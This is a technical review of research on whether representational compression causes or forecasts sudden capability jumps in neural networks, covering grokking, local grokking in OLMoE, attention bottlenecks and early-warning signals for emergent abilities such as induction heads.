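### Local grokking in OLMoE

If compression marks a switch from memorising to generalising, as in grokking, language models should also show compression when they make that switch. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for such switches in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

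They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and sampled 10,000 training texts in each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. They counted a text as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They set the thresholds so that 20–25% of the texts qualified before the end of training. Before testing the model on benchmarks in the same areas, they lightly fine-tuned it so that it could follow the instructions.

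Different texts met the criterion for memorisation at different times, and benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after many had met it. More texts had to meet it before accuracy rose in mathematics and code than in the other two areas. Li, Fan and Zhou then grouped the texts by when the model memorised them and the benchmark questions by when its answers became reliably right, and paired groups with similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy jumped well after the loss on the training texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts memorised later. They call this local grokking.

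The jumps come partly from how researchers group the questions. Suppose a model's accuracy on a benchmark rises smoothly from 30% to 70%. The model starts to answer each newly learned question reliably at some checkpoint. If researchers group the questions by that checkpoint, accuracy within each group will jump there, even though the overall curve is smooth.

The grouping doesn't produce the delay in the same way, but the delay has other possible explanations. Answering a mathematics question may be harder than predicting the next token of a web page on the same subject. Local grokking is also not grokking in the original sense, because the loss criterion for "memorised" doesn't match the word's usual meaning. OLMoE saw most texts only about once, so the loss on a text could be low before the model had trained on it. Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge that earlier work might call this generalisation.

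Their evidence from inside the model is more relevant to compression. For each text, they listed the experts that contributed most in each layer. They then compared pairs of texts by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. Early in training, most texts took nearly the same route through the experts. The routes diverged as the model memorised the texts, then became more similar again.

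This is another expansion followed by a contraction, but it did not occur everywhere. The early layers changed most, while routes through the final layer became less similar after memorisation. Routes for mathematics texts and code texts also did not steadily become more similar to each other, which suggests that only related texts came to share routes.

The distance between routes correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, at −0.93 to −0.98 depending on the area. The training loss had no consistent relationship with accuracy. But each correlation covers fewer than ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy began its sustained rise. Any measure that changed steadily over that period would correlate strongly with accuracy. There are also too few checkpoints to tell whether the routes converged suddenly or slowly.

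### Expansion or contraction?

Across these pretraining experiments, no single direction of change goes with a new ability:

| Ability | Measure | Change around the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar in BERT | Intrinsic dimension | Rose before the gain, then fell |
| Common token sequences in the 3-million-weight model | LLC | Rose |
| In-context learning in the same model | LLC | Rose, after a brief fall |
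| In-context learning in the regression network | LLC | Rose |
| SciQ in Pythia | Effective rank | Rose, then fell |
| TriviaQA in Pythia | Effective rank | Mostly fell |
| Benchmarks in OLMoE | Distance between routes | Fell |

Three of the seven abilities appeared as the model's representations expanded, and two as they contracted. The other two fit neither pattern. Seven cases are too few to estimate how common each pattern is, especially since some come from the same models.

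However, the split between expansion and contraction does follow the type of measure. All three clear expansions are in the model's complexity, and both clear contractions are in how it represents or routes its inputs. Both can happen in the same model. Urdshals and colleagues found that the weights of the Pythia models became harder to compress as training went on. The models' representations nevertheless contracted in the last phase, and only this contraction could reasonably be called compression.

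The internal changes also vary greatly in speed. In BERT, the expansion took place within about 10,000 of the 300,000 steps that Chen and colleagues analysed. The fall in the LLC before induction heads formed took about 2,000 steps. In OLMo and Pythia, the expansion and contraction lasted for nearly all of pretraining after the warmup, and OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further rounds late in its run. The information about the current token that Conklin and colleagues measured in OLMo-2 7B declined just as gradually.

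Phases this long cannot explain why an ability appears at one moment and not another. An ability could also appear in the same phase in many models without any connection between the two, because language models acquire skills in a broadly consistent order across random starting points, model families and mixtures of training data (*Logic Before Language*, 2026).

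## Does compression cause the jump?

Compression and a sudden gain might coincide for three reasons. Compression could cause the gain, if a network cannot generalise until it has discarded an unnecessarily large encoding. The gain could allow compression, if a network needs less to apply a rule than it needed to find it. Or a third process, such as weight decay or the slow growth of one useful component, could cause both.

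The order of events doesn't settle the matter, because a third process can affect complexity first and performance later. Interventions are more informative:

| Intervention | Compression produces the gain | The gain permits compression | A third process produces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the network early | The gain comes earlier | The gain comes no earlier, and perhaps later | The gain keeps its date |
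| Prevent compression | The gain comes late or never | The gain comes as usual | The gain comes as usual |
| Give the network the ability directly | No prediction | Compression comes earlier too | Compression keeps its date |

### The same features with and without a jump

Manning-Coe and colleagues removed the jump by rescaling only the initial weights, which let them compare networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily. On addition modulo 113, both kinds of network learned to represent numbers by frequencies. The researchers scored how strongly each neuron concentrates on a single frequency, with 0.5 meaning an equal mix of one sine and one cosine. The grokked networks averaged 0.43 and the others averaged 0.53.

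The second task comes from the Ising model, a simple physical model of magnetism. The network receives a 16 by 16 grid of spins that point up or down and classifies the pattern as ordered or disordered. Here too, both kinds of network learned the same feature, the energy of the grid, which rises with the number of pairs of neighbouring spins that point in opposite directions.

The networks differed more in how many weights they could lose. On modular addition, smaller initial weights made the steadily trained networks more compressible but also raised their final training loss. In the most extreme case, Manning-Coe and colleagues removed 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. They call this five times the compression achieved in grokking, but the comparison is uneven because the extreme networks had ten times the weight decay of those in the main experiments and their frequency representation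 had almost broken down. Raising weight decay by another 30% stopped the networks from learning at all. Even the milder advantage of steady training disappeared when each training step used 200 examples instead of 64.

Still, a network can evidently become very compressible without a jump and, to some extent, jump without becoming very compressible. Among the networks that grokked on modular addition, the initial scale made no significant difference to the final compressibility, although it controls how long grokking takes. Compressibility was also unrelated to the test loss on this task. A network's final compressibility is therefore weak evidence of how it reached that state.

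Compressibility on modular addition peaked just after the plateau ended, then fell. The peak was 67% above the later level in grokking networks and 50% above it in those that learned steadily. Since the peak appears in both, it seems to accompany learning the task rather than the delay. The rise to the peak may overlap with the gain, so the peak's timing doesn't rule out that compression contributed to the gain.

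The jump in the Ising networks is harder to explain by any kind of hidden preparation. Neurons in the modular addition networks kept concentrating on their frequencies throughout the plateau, but in the Ising networks the correlation between neurons and energy stayed flat in every layer until the jump. The weights moved almost straight towards zero, as they would under weight decay alone. Shrinking all weights by the same factor doesn't change the effective rank or the order in which pruning removes them, so the jump followed a change that was not compression in any useful sense. However, Manning-Coe and colleagues tracked only energy and magnetisation, so another useful feature could have formed undetected.

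### Gains that add a dimension

The linear network behind Levine's staircase is a clear counterexample to the general claim. It has no memorised answers to replace and no weight decay, but it still improves in jumps. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated how long the network takes to learn a pattern of strength s. If its own strength on that pattern starts at u₀, it reaches u after

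t = (τ/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

where τ sets the time scale. Putting u = s/2 gives the time to learn half of the pattern:

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With u₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 2 at about 1.9τ and one of strength 1 at about 3.45τ. Each newly learned pattern adds a dimension to what the network computes.

The effective rank gives a less tidy picture, because it ignores overall size. Applied to the network's input-output map, it counts two equally tiny values as two full dimensions:

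| Time | Strength on the strong pattern | Strength on the weak pattern | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| 1τ | 0.05 | 0.007 | 1.4 |
| 2τ | 1.20 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 5τ | 2.00 | 0.96 | 1.9 |

The effective rank falls during the first plateau and the first jump, then rises during the second jump. Judged by effective rank alone, the first jump looks like compression and the second like expansion, even though the same process, growth from a small starting value, produces both.

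The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the patterns separate. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found that it also approximates linear networks that start with small random weights. It approximated a nonlinear network on one task too, but they expected the accuracy for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the idea to other architectures. The best solution for a network with one hidden unit also exists in a wider network, with the extra units set to zero. The gradient there is still zero, but the point is now usually a saddle, where the loss can fall in some direction. Training slows near the saddle, speeds up once another effective unit has grown large enough to affect the loss noticeably, and slows again near the next saddle.

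The unit that a network adds with each drop in the loss depends on its architecture. A linear network adds a rank, a ReLU network adds a bend in its output function, a convolutional network adds a filter, and a simplified attention model adds an attention head. The timing depends on the data and the initial weights. For example, a linear network learns two equally strong patterns at the same time, so its rank rises by two in one drop.

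These saddles provably exist in a broad class of networks, but the account of how training moves between them relies partly on heuristic arguments about two-layer models with small initial weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls it an open problem to prove the account for the whole of training, especially in deeper networks. *Position* (2025) nevertheless applies a similar linear model to emergent abilities. The model learns frequent skills before rare ones, each along an S-shaped curve, and it matches how skills emerge in a two-layer ReLU network.

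This refutes the claim that sudden gains are always moments of compression. It leaves open whether compression causes the gain in grokking, where the network starts from memorised answers rather than from almost nothing.

### Room to search

A network may even need a large representation to find a small solution. Suppose the input is 100 values, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them. A handful of neurons can compute that product, but training first has to find the right three among 161,700 possible triples.

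The network has to find the right one from its gradients. Each gradient signal is a correlation between the right answers and something that one neuron computes. The 161,700 candidate rules are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of a signal's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1, if the signal itself has a size of at most 1. If noise hides correlations below r, a single signal can therefore detect at most 1/r² of the rules. Every neuron supplies 100 signals, one for each input. A network that could detect any of the rules from the start would need at least 161,700 × r²/100 neurons:

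| Smallest detectable correlation, r | Neurons needed to start learning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | at least 405 |
| 0.1 | at least 17 |
| 0.01 | no useful limit |

Neurons that compute nearly the same thing add little to this search. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) therefore replace the number of neurons with an effective width, the number of directions needed to approximate all the neurons' activities. They prove that when k of the D inputs matter, a version of this width that ignores the signs of the weights must be about D^(k−1) · r², up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. Averaging over more examples lowers r, so a network can compensate for a narrow representation with more data or time.

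In this setting, compressing the representation too early would prevent the gain, and a compact representation is enough only once the network has found the rule. This supports the view that the gain permits compression. However, the theorem concerns the width at the start of training, for a learner whose first layer stays frozen if its feedback is uninformative. It doesn't prove that a network will shrink after finding the rule.

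### Compact and stuck

Gopalani and Hu trained a transformer to add neighbouring numbers, and its representations were most compact while it was failing at the task. The vectors at different output positions weren't parallel at the start but became parallel early in training. After about 50 steps, around 80% of the network's outputs were the same as the next one. Weight decay can't explain this, since Gopalani and Hu didn't use any.

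To solve the task, each output position has to attend to the two numbers it must add. The share of attention on the right positions rose gradually, and it had clearly increased between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was barely falling. Gopalani and Hu then intervened on different parts of the network:

| Intervention | Similarity of the vectors | Loss plateau |
|---|---|---|
| None | Peaked at about 0.95 | Long |
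| Multiply attention to the right positions by 10 | Peaked at about 0.6, very briefly | Shorter |
| Multiply it by 0.2 or 0.5 | Stayed high for longer | Longer |
| Fix the embeddings and the weights that set attention at their final values | Peaked at about 0.45 | None of note |
| Also fix the attention layer's other weights | Peaked at about 0.15 | None of note |
| Fix only the embeddings and output layer, or only the MLP layers after attention | Still collapsed | Still long |

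These results are good evidence that slow learning of attention is the bottleneck and prolongs both the collapse and the plateau. They do not show that the collapse itself slows the network's learning. To test that, someone would have to spread the vectors apart without correcting the attention.

In a simpler task, the network only had to repeat the first number. One training step raised the similarity to about 0.5, but the loss had no noticeable plateau, which suggests that collapse is harmless when the outputs should be alike.

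Language models also collapse in this way very early in training. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the similarity rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to more than 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. This measure compares positions within one generated text, so it doesn't show how compact the representations are across different texts. But this is another case in which a network improves as its representations spread out.

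### Abilities that arrive by chance

Attention also seems to be the bottleneck for some abilities of small language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, with each size trained from ten random starting points. One test lists the numbers from 1 to 9, starts the list again, and stops after 8. A model counts as having the ability if it gives 9 the highest probability.

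Models of the same size acquired this ability at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In individual runs, the probability of the right answer jumped too, so the test's threshold did not create the jump. At the same time, some attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the previous token or the token to copy.

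Baherwani and colleagues then copied attention patterns from the first checkpoint with the ability into the checkpoint before it, typically 1,000 steps earlier. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the later model's performance. They found the same on two other kinds of task, completing a pattern and working out which person a sentence refers to. So the earlier model already had most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns. The 16 heads were the ones with the largest effect on the same example, so the experiment shows that their patterns were sufficient but doesn't show that they were necessary.

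In a controlled task, a small transformer read 16 binary digits and wrote 16 more. Each output depended on three of the inputs, and the model had to learn which three. The loss fell in separate drops, one for each output the model learned. During one drop, two attention heads went from attending almost uniformly to attending to the three relevant positions.

The attention pattern takes more information to describe after it narrows, even though the narrowing might look like compression. A uniform pattern needs no list of positions. Specifying three positions out of 16 takes log₂ 560, or about 9 bits, and the network has to learn a separate choice for every output. As in the linear network, each jump adds to what the network has learned.

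When Baherwani and colleagues biased the model's attention towards the right positions from the start, it learned almost at once. In a second task, the model had to predict how a row of coloured cells would change. Longer rows lengthened the plateau, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the same kind of bias, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

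The experiments did not measure rank or description length, so compression could still have accompanied these gains. The language models also had fewer than a billion weights, and the abilities were basic. But the interventions did not have to compress anything to make the gains happen earlier.

Barez and colleagues describe a similar result for induction heads from Olsson and colleagues, who changed the architecture so that attention could use information about the preceding token directly, without a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired a form of in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In the small transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied, complexity fell before a gain in only one stage, when previous-token heads strengthened. Olsson and colleagues' result suggests that access to information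 about the preceding token mattered more for that gain than the fall in complexity did, although the two groups studied different models.

### Two speeds in grokking

Kumar and colleagues explain grokking as a shift from lazy learning to rich learning, in which the features change. Their explanation does not involve compression.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) refines the account by dividing a network into two parts. The encoder is everything up to the last hidden layer, and the readout is the final layer, which turns the encoder's vectors into answers. Either part can delay generalisation, the encoder by not yet separating unseen inputs, or the readout by fitting the training examples too closely.

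They judge the encoder by its critical dimension. To measure it, they project its vectors onto random subspaces and check whether a linear rule can still separate the answers. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time. If features stayed fixed until the jump, the critical dimension should stay fixed until then too.

It did not. On modular addition, rearrangements of objects and a sparse parity task, roughly 20–80% of its total fall on training inputs and 5–50% of its total fall on unseen inputs came before test accuracy began to rise. The cloud of vectors for each answer also became smaller and lower-dimensional over training, which is a form of representation compression.

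This is some of the best evidence that compression could contribute to grokking, because part of the compression happens early enough. But the lower end of the range for unseen inputs is only 5%, and those are the inputs the network has to improve on. Chou and colleagues also did not intervene on the critical dimension, so its fall may be just another sign that the encoder is learning the task.

Before the jump, however, the encoder's features steered the readout's updates towards the right answers much better for training examples than for unseen ones. This gap shrank as the network generalised, and was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. A gradually improving encoder and a readout biased towards the training examples can therefore produce a sudden rise in accuracy without a sudden change in the representation.

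In a well-known experiment, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the initial weights and using only 1,000 training images. Chou and colleagues found that the representation in this setup got worse before the jump. Its critical dimension rose, and a newly fitted linear readout became less accurate. Neither effect appeared under standard training. Sakamoto and Sato also enlarged the initial weights to make a digit network grok, so the compression they saw at the jump may partly be a recovery from a decline earlier in training.

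### What regularisation can prove

Regularisation is the most common way to push a network towards compression. Stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation, often makes grokking happen earlier, as one would expect if compression caused the jump. But weight decay also weakens memorised answers, lowers the weight norm and prevents some rounding errors, and any of these could change when grokking happens. The spectral-entropy penalty that DeMoss and colleagues used targets rank more directly, but they combined it with weight decay and noise.

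Other experiments count against a simple link between compactness and generalisation. Nanda and colleagues' dropout networks grokked with less compact embeddings, and in most settings Truong's networks grokked long before their rank stopped falling. Compression after a gain can't have caused it, but compression that began earlier might have.

Intervening on particular components has had clearer effects. Correcting attention removes the plateau in small transformers, and suppressing grammatical attention in BERT reduces its gain in grammar. So far, there is stronger evidence that specific structures cause sudden gains than that compression does.

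A cleaner test of compression could use what Barez and colleagues call a forked run, in which researchers start several continuations from the same checkpoint and vary one factor. They could fork a grokking run during its plateau and lower the effective rank of the weights in one branch, while holding the weight norm and training loss constant. In a second branch, they would change the weights by the same amount without changing the rank, and they would let a third continue untouched. If compression drives the jump, the jump should come earlier only in the first branch. The researchers would need to repeat this from many starting points, because chance alone can shift a gain by thousands of steps.

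## Can a coming jump be forecast from a network's internals?

Compression could warn of a jump without causing it, as a falling barometer warns of a storm. A forecast gives a date, or a range of dates, before performance rises, but many methods described as predictive give no advance warning. Some locate a jump only once it is over, such as the break formula that Chen and colleagues applied to BERT, which needs measurements from after the break. Others detect a jump as it happens, which anyone can do by watching the loss start to drop.

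### What a forecast has to report

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) proposes rules for scoring forecasts. The forecaster sees only the measurements up to the current step and may raise one alarm per run. The lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the jump, and an alarm after the jump earns no credit.

An alarm's lead time means little without its false-alarm rate. An alarm that always sounds at step 100 comes before every later jump, often by a wide margin, and only runs in which the ability never appears can show that it doesn't predict anything. But a network may lack an ability only because training stopped too soon, in which case the alarm may have been right. Howe therefore also trains networks that cannot acquire the ability, for instance by removing the examples that would teach it.

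A forecast also needs an interval for when the jump will occur. A 90% interval should contain the jump in about nine out of ten new runs. Researchers can check this, and they should fix every threshold before those runs begin. A correlation between alarm times and jump times doesn't show that a rule can forecast, because a rule that detects each jump only as it starts can rank the runs perfectly by jump time without giving any advance warning.

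The lead time also depends on how the jump is defined. In one run reported in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, the warning signal appeared 2,300 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, but 5,800 steps before it held at 98%.

### A collapse that comes before everything

Billa's experiments are the most direct attempt to use representational compression to forecast a jump. Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million weights, each on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty. At each checkpoint, Billa gave the network 200 examples of a task and calculated the effective rank (RankMe) of its last layer's activations.

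On every task, the effective rank fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Its lowest value on modular arithmetic was about 2 at every network size, which would fit a circular representation, but on multiplication the lowest value rose with network size. The effective rank collapsed most in the layers nearest the output. In the network with 25 million weights, for example, the lowest effective rank on modular arithmetic was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last.

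Billa classed addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication as hard. At the middle level of difficulty, the collapse came before accuracy reached 50% in all 54 cases (three tasks at all six network sizes, each from three random starting points).

This record is less impressive than it looks, because Billa classified tasks as hard or easy by how late the networks learned them. Easy tasks typically took fewer than 2,500 steps and hard ones thousands more. Since the collapse was over by about step 1,000 on every task, it was bound to happen before the networks learned nearly any of the hard ones. A warning issued at step 1,000 of every run, without examining the network, would have had the same record. The learning rate was also gradually increased over the first 1,000 steps, so the collapse may be a feature of early training in general.

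The timing of the collapse also doesn't predict when a gain will come. The smallest network reached 50% on the middle level of addition at step 5,700 and of multiplication at step 6,900. Other networks went through the collapse at the same early stage but took 43,000 to 56,000 steps to learn the hardest multiplication problems. Billa found that the effective rank during the collapse separated hard tasks from easy ones, but within each group it predicted the order of learning no better than chance.

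The same weakness affects the longest lead in the paper. Billa also examined Pythia language models on logical deduction problems, which involve putting things in order:

| | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest effective rank | 7.8, at step 32 | 6.8, at step 32 |
| Recovery | By step 1,000 | By step 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 0% until step 10,000, 24% at 50,000, 50% at 143,000 | Peaked at 28% at step 100,000, then fell to 4% |

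Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps for the larger model, measured from the recovery to step 50,000, when the model still got only 24% of the problems right. Under the 50% rule used for the other tasks, the gap would be about 142,000 steps. More importantly, the smaller model went through the same collapse and recovery but never acquired the ability, so predicting the ability from the collapse would have given a false alarm.

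Billa's smallest network is another case. Its representations of multiplication problems collapsed like those of the other networks, but it never reached 50% on products of two two-digit numbers in 100,000 steps. This case is weaker because the network did learn easier products. The largest network didn't learn the hardest products either, but Billa stopped training it at step 18,000, so it might have learned them with more training. Billa concludes that effective rank shows whether an ability is coming but not when. The failures on Pythia-410M and the smallest network contradict the claim that effective rank shows whether an ability is coming.

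The log-probability of the right answer often moved before the collapse was complete. In the smallest network, the collapse came before log-probability reached its midpoint on every hard task the network learned. In the network with 85 million weights, this happened in only 22% of cases. The midpoint is halfway between a run's first and last values, so nobody can calculate it until the run ends, but the comparison suggests effective rank gave little earlier warning than a simple score.

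Billa also found that the geometry of small models can be used to predict that of larger ones. Ordering seven benchmarks by effective rank gave nearly the same order in Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B at 71 of 72 checkpoints. A small run might therefore show when a large model's representations will collapse, but not when the large model will learn logical deduction.

### Answers that are readable before the network gives them

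Billa took a different approach, training linear probes to read the correct next token from the last layer. At the last checkpoint before accuracy reached 50%, the probes got about 75–80% of tokens right on addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication in the smallest network.

Some of this apparent head start comes from scoring, because the probe is scored on each token and the network on the whole answer. If each digit of a three-digit sum is right with probability 0.75 and errors are independent, the whole sum is right 42% of the time. The smallest network's accuracy on addition at that checkpoint was 43%. The probes can also learn part of a task themselves. When the task was comparing two numbers, they did well even with an untrained network.

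Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, controlled for this more strictly. Lam-Muir trained a transformer with 30 million weights to follow chains of relations between 40 entities, and used a probe to predict the correct answers to questions the network still got wrong. When the questions used English-like sentences, the probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an untrained network and 4.8% for a baseline based only on how common each answer was. With symbols instead of sentences, the probe was right 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for both the untrained network and the baseline. Some information about the correct answers was therefore present while the network still got them wrong, but the signal was weak.

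Lam-Muir then tried to follow the signal through training but found that the method could not measure how it changed. The probe used only questions the network hadn't yet answered correctly, so each question dropped out once the network learned it. A rise or fall in the curve might have reflected only this change in the questions. A fixed set of questions would have avoided the problem, but no set covering all 40 answers stayed unlearned for long enough.

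### Warnings that don't give a date

The earliest warnings in the grokking literature came from the loss curve. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of step size and weight decay. They measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps and compared this with accuracy on unseen sums at step 10,000. Settings with similar early oscillations tended to have similar final accuracy, so they proposed using the oscillations to abandon unpromising runs early.

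The method predicts whether a network will generalise, but not when. Notsawo and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, and some networks that had not generalised by step 10,000 might have done so later. The compared networks also had different training settings. Step size and weight decay affect both the oscillations and generalisation, so the oscillations may add little to a prediction based on the settings alone.

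Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures the curvature of the loss, using the fact that the order of two training steps matters on a curved surface. Starting from the same weights, Xu takes a step on batch A of the training data and then one on batch B, and repeats this in the opposite order. The "commutator defect" is

D = distance between the two end points / (length of first step on A × length of first step on B)

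where both lengths are measured from the shared starting weights. If each step has length 0.01 and the end points are 0.002 apart, D is 20. The alarm sounds when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level.

In all 12 runs that grokked, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. But Xu also trained networks on two arithmetic rules that they never learned to generalise, and in those networks the defect grew to 30–50 times its early level, well past the tenfold mark. In the networks that grokked, the defect eventually grew more than 500-fold, which clearly separates the two groups in hindsight. But their curves overlapped early in training, so the alarm could not tell which networks would grok.

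The follow-up paper, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports no false positives in six control runs. What it counts, however, is that none of the controls grokked, not that the alarm stayed silent in them. It also shows how loosely the alarm is tied to the date of the jump. These three networks learned to translate commands into actions with identical settings but different random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights:

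| Alarm | Grokking | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | Step 1,800 | 800 |
| Step 1,500 | Step 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Step 1,500 | Step 16,000 | 14,500 |

The paper nevertheless fits a tight curve to the lead, which is the grokking step minus the alarm step: lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18, with an R² of 0.99. This formula can't forecast grokking because it needs the grokking step as an input. The good fit is also partly automatic, because if alarms always come early in training, the lead is close to the grokking step itself. For runs that grok after about step 39,000, the formula gives an impossible lead, larger than the grokking step. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps.

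The local learning coefficient (LLC) has not predicted when a jump will occur either. Cullen and colleagues found that it tracked the onset of generalisation, which Billa describes as tracking without predicting. For a network with K hidden units that square their inputs, learning arithmetic modulo p, Cullen and colleagues derive an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2 at a typical solution, provided K is not too large. This formula does not include step size or training time, so a date would be hard to derive from it.

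Billa's measurements of the LLC in the smallest network support the same conclusion. The LLC peaked around step 400 and then declined steadily, with no distinct change before the network gained an ability.

In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026), Hennick and Corlouer take their warning signals from physics. One is a version of heat capacity calculated from a spectrum. Heat capacity often peaks near a phase transition. According to Howe, they applied such signals to four kinds of transition but gave no lead times, calibrated intervals or false-alarm rates, and did not compare the signals with simpler ones. How well the signals forecast a jump is therefore unknown.

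### Timing from the training settings

For one ability, researchers can estimate the date before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied when language models form induction heads, which let them copy earlier text. They varied the batch size B, the number of sequences per training step, and the context size C, the number of tokens per sequence. The heads formed after about

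U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

training steps. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. With 128 sequences it gives about 1,300. The larger batch halves the number of steps but uses nearly four times as much text.

In models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, the number of weights had no significant effect on when the heads formed. Predicted and observed amounts of training text had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the equation's accuracy. Both amounts are the number of steps multiplied by the number of tokens per step, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so they would have varied enormously even if every model had formed its heads after the same number of steps.

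Aoyama and colleagues also tested whether the heads would form at all, using artificial text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it as before. When 10% of tokens were reappearances, the heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. Copying earlier text does little to improve a network's predictions if the copied token is rarely correct.

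A forecast based on a run's settings can be made before training begins, without measuring anything inside the network. But it places the jump at the same point in training for every run with the same settings. An internal signal is worth measuring only if it explains differences between such runs. Baherwani and colleagues found that these differences can be large for some abilities.

### Forecasting from one attention head

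An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the appearance of the previous-token head should give warning of the induction head. To test this, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different seeds. Their training text came from an artificial language in which each token influenced the next and some sequences repeated. The repeats came at varying distances so that the networks couldn't copy by always looking back the same number of positions.

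The alarm went off when a head in the first layer reached a previous-token score of 0.10. This score measures how strongly a head attends to the token just before. The jump was the first point where a repeat reduced the loss by at least 2 in two tests in a row. A reduction of 2 raises the typical probability of the right token about sevenfold.

The jumps came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe compared several signals:

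| Signal | Rank correlation with the date of the jump | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Best threshold on the training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early, slight improvement at copying | −0.03 | No useful forecast |

The loss ordered the runs just as well, but mostly by detecting each jump as it began. In at least one run, it crossed its threshold only after the jump. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone, and on that measure the previous-token head did no better than the loss. Howe added the comparison of lead times later, although it is clearly the one that matters for a forecast.

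To build intervals, Howe predicted that each jump would come 975 steps after the alarm and used 15 of the runs to measure the error. The resulting interval was 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. For an alarm at step 5,500, the forecast would have been steps 6,325 to 6,625. A forecast based only on the settings and the results of earlier runs could have given a range of 1,750 steps, so the internal signal made the forecast nearly six times as precise.

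Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new runs, including some with settings that it had never met:

| Runs | Jumps inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Other 15 seeds, original settings | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, fewer repeats | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The runs used to count false alarms came from networks that could not form induction heads, because their text contained no repeats or, in five cases, because they had only one layer. These results are far stronger than showing that one event usually comes before another, but the false-alarm rate is still uncertain. Even zero alarms in 15 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, and one-layer networks are easy cases because they can't form the mechanism at all.

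Public language models show the same order of events. After 1.07 billion training tokens, Pythia models had strong previous-token heads but almost no induction, which appeared by the next checkpoint Howe examined. Two generations of OLMo also had a checkpoint with previous-token heads but not yet induction. These models can't be used to test the forecast, because their checkpoints are too far apart and too few runs share the same settings.

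### A language that fools the alarm

In the original language, a previous-token head was useful only for copying repeated text. Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the next token depended partly on the one before the current token, so that attending to the previous token improved prediction whether or not the text contained repeats.

The warning signal gave a false alarm in all 10 networks that could not learn induction, between steps 650 and 4,400. The attention head was a necessary part of the induction mechanism, but it also served another purpose in the network.

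Howe solved the problem by requiring the previous-token signal and a slight improvement at copying to appear in the same test. Neither signal was reliable alone, since the copying signal also gave two false alarms. Together they gave none in the 10 blocked runs or in the original language's 10 runs without repeats. In the 10 trap-language networks that did learn induction, the combined alarms came in exactly the same order as the jumps, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

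Howe had chosen the combined rule before these runs, which makes the result more convincing. But the trap tested only one alternative use of previous-token attention. A network trained on ordinary text has many other uses for it, any of which could set off an alarm based on previous-token attention alone. Two earlier designs of the trap had also failed because the language was either impossible to learn or so rich that induction did not form in time.

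### A fraction of the way

The fixed lead of 975 steps depends on how fast the network learns. When Howe halved the step size, the gap between the alarm and the jump became 2.27 times as long. The new gap, about 2,200 steps, would have fallen outside the original interval by more than 1,000 steps. Halving the batch size had a similar effect.

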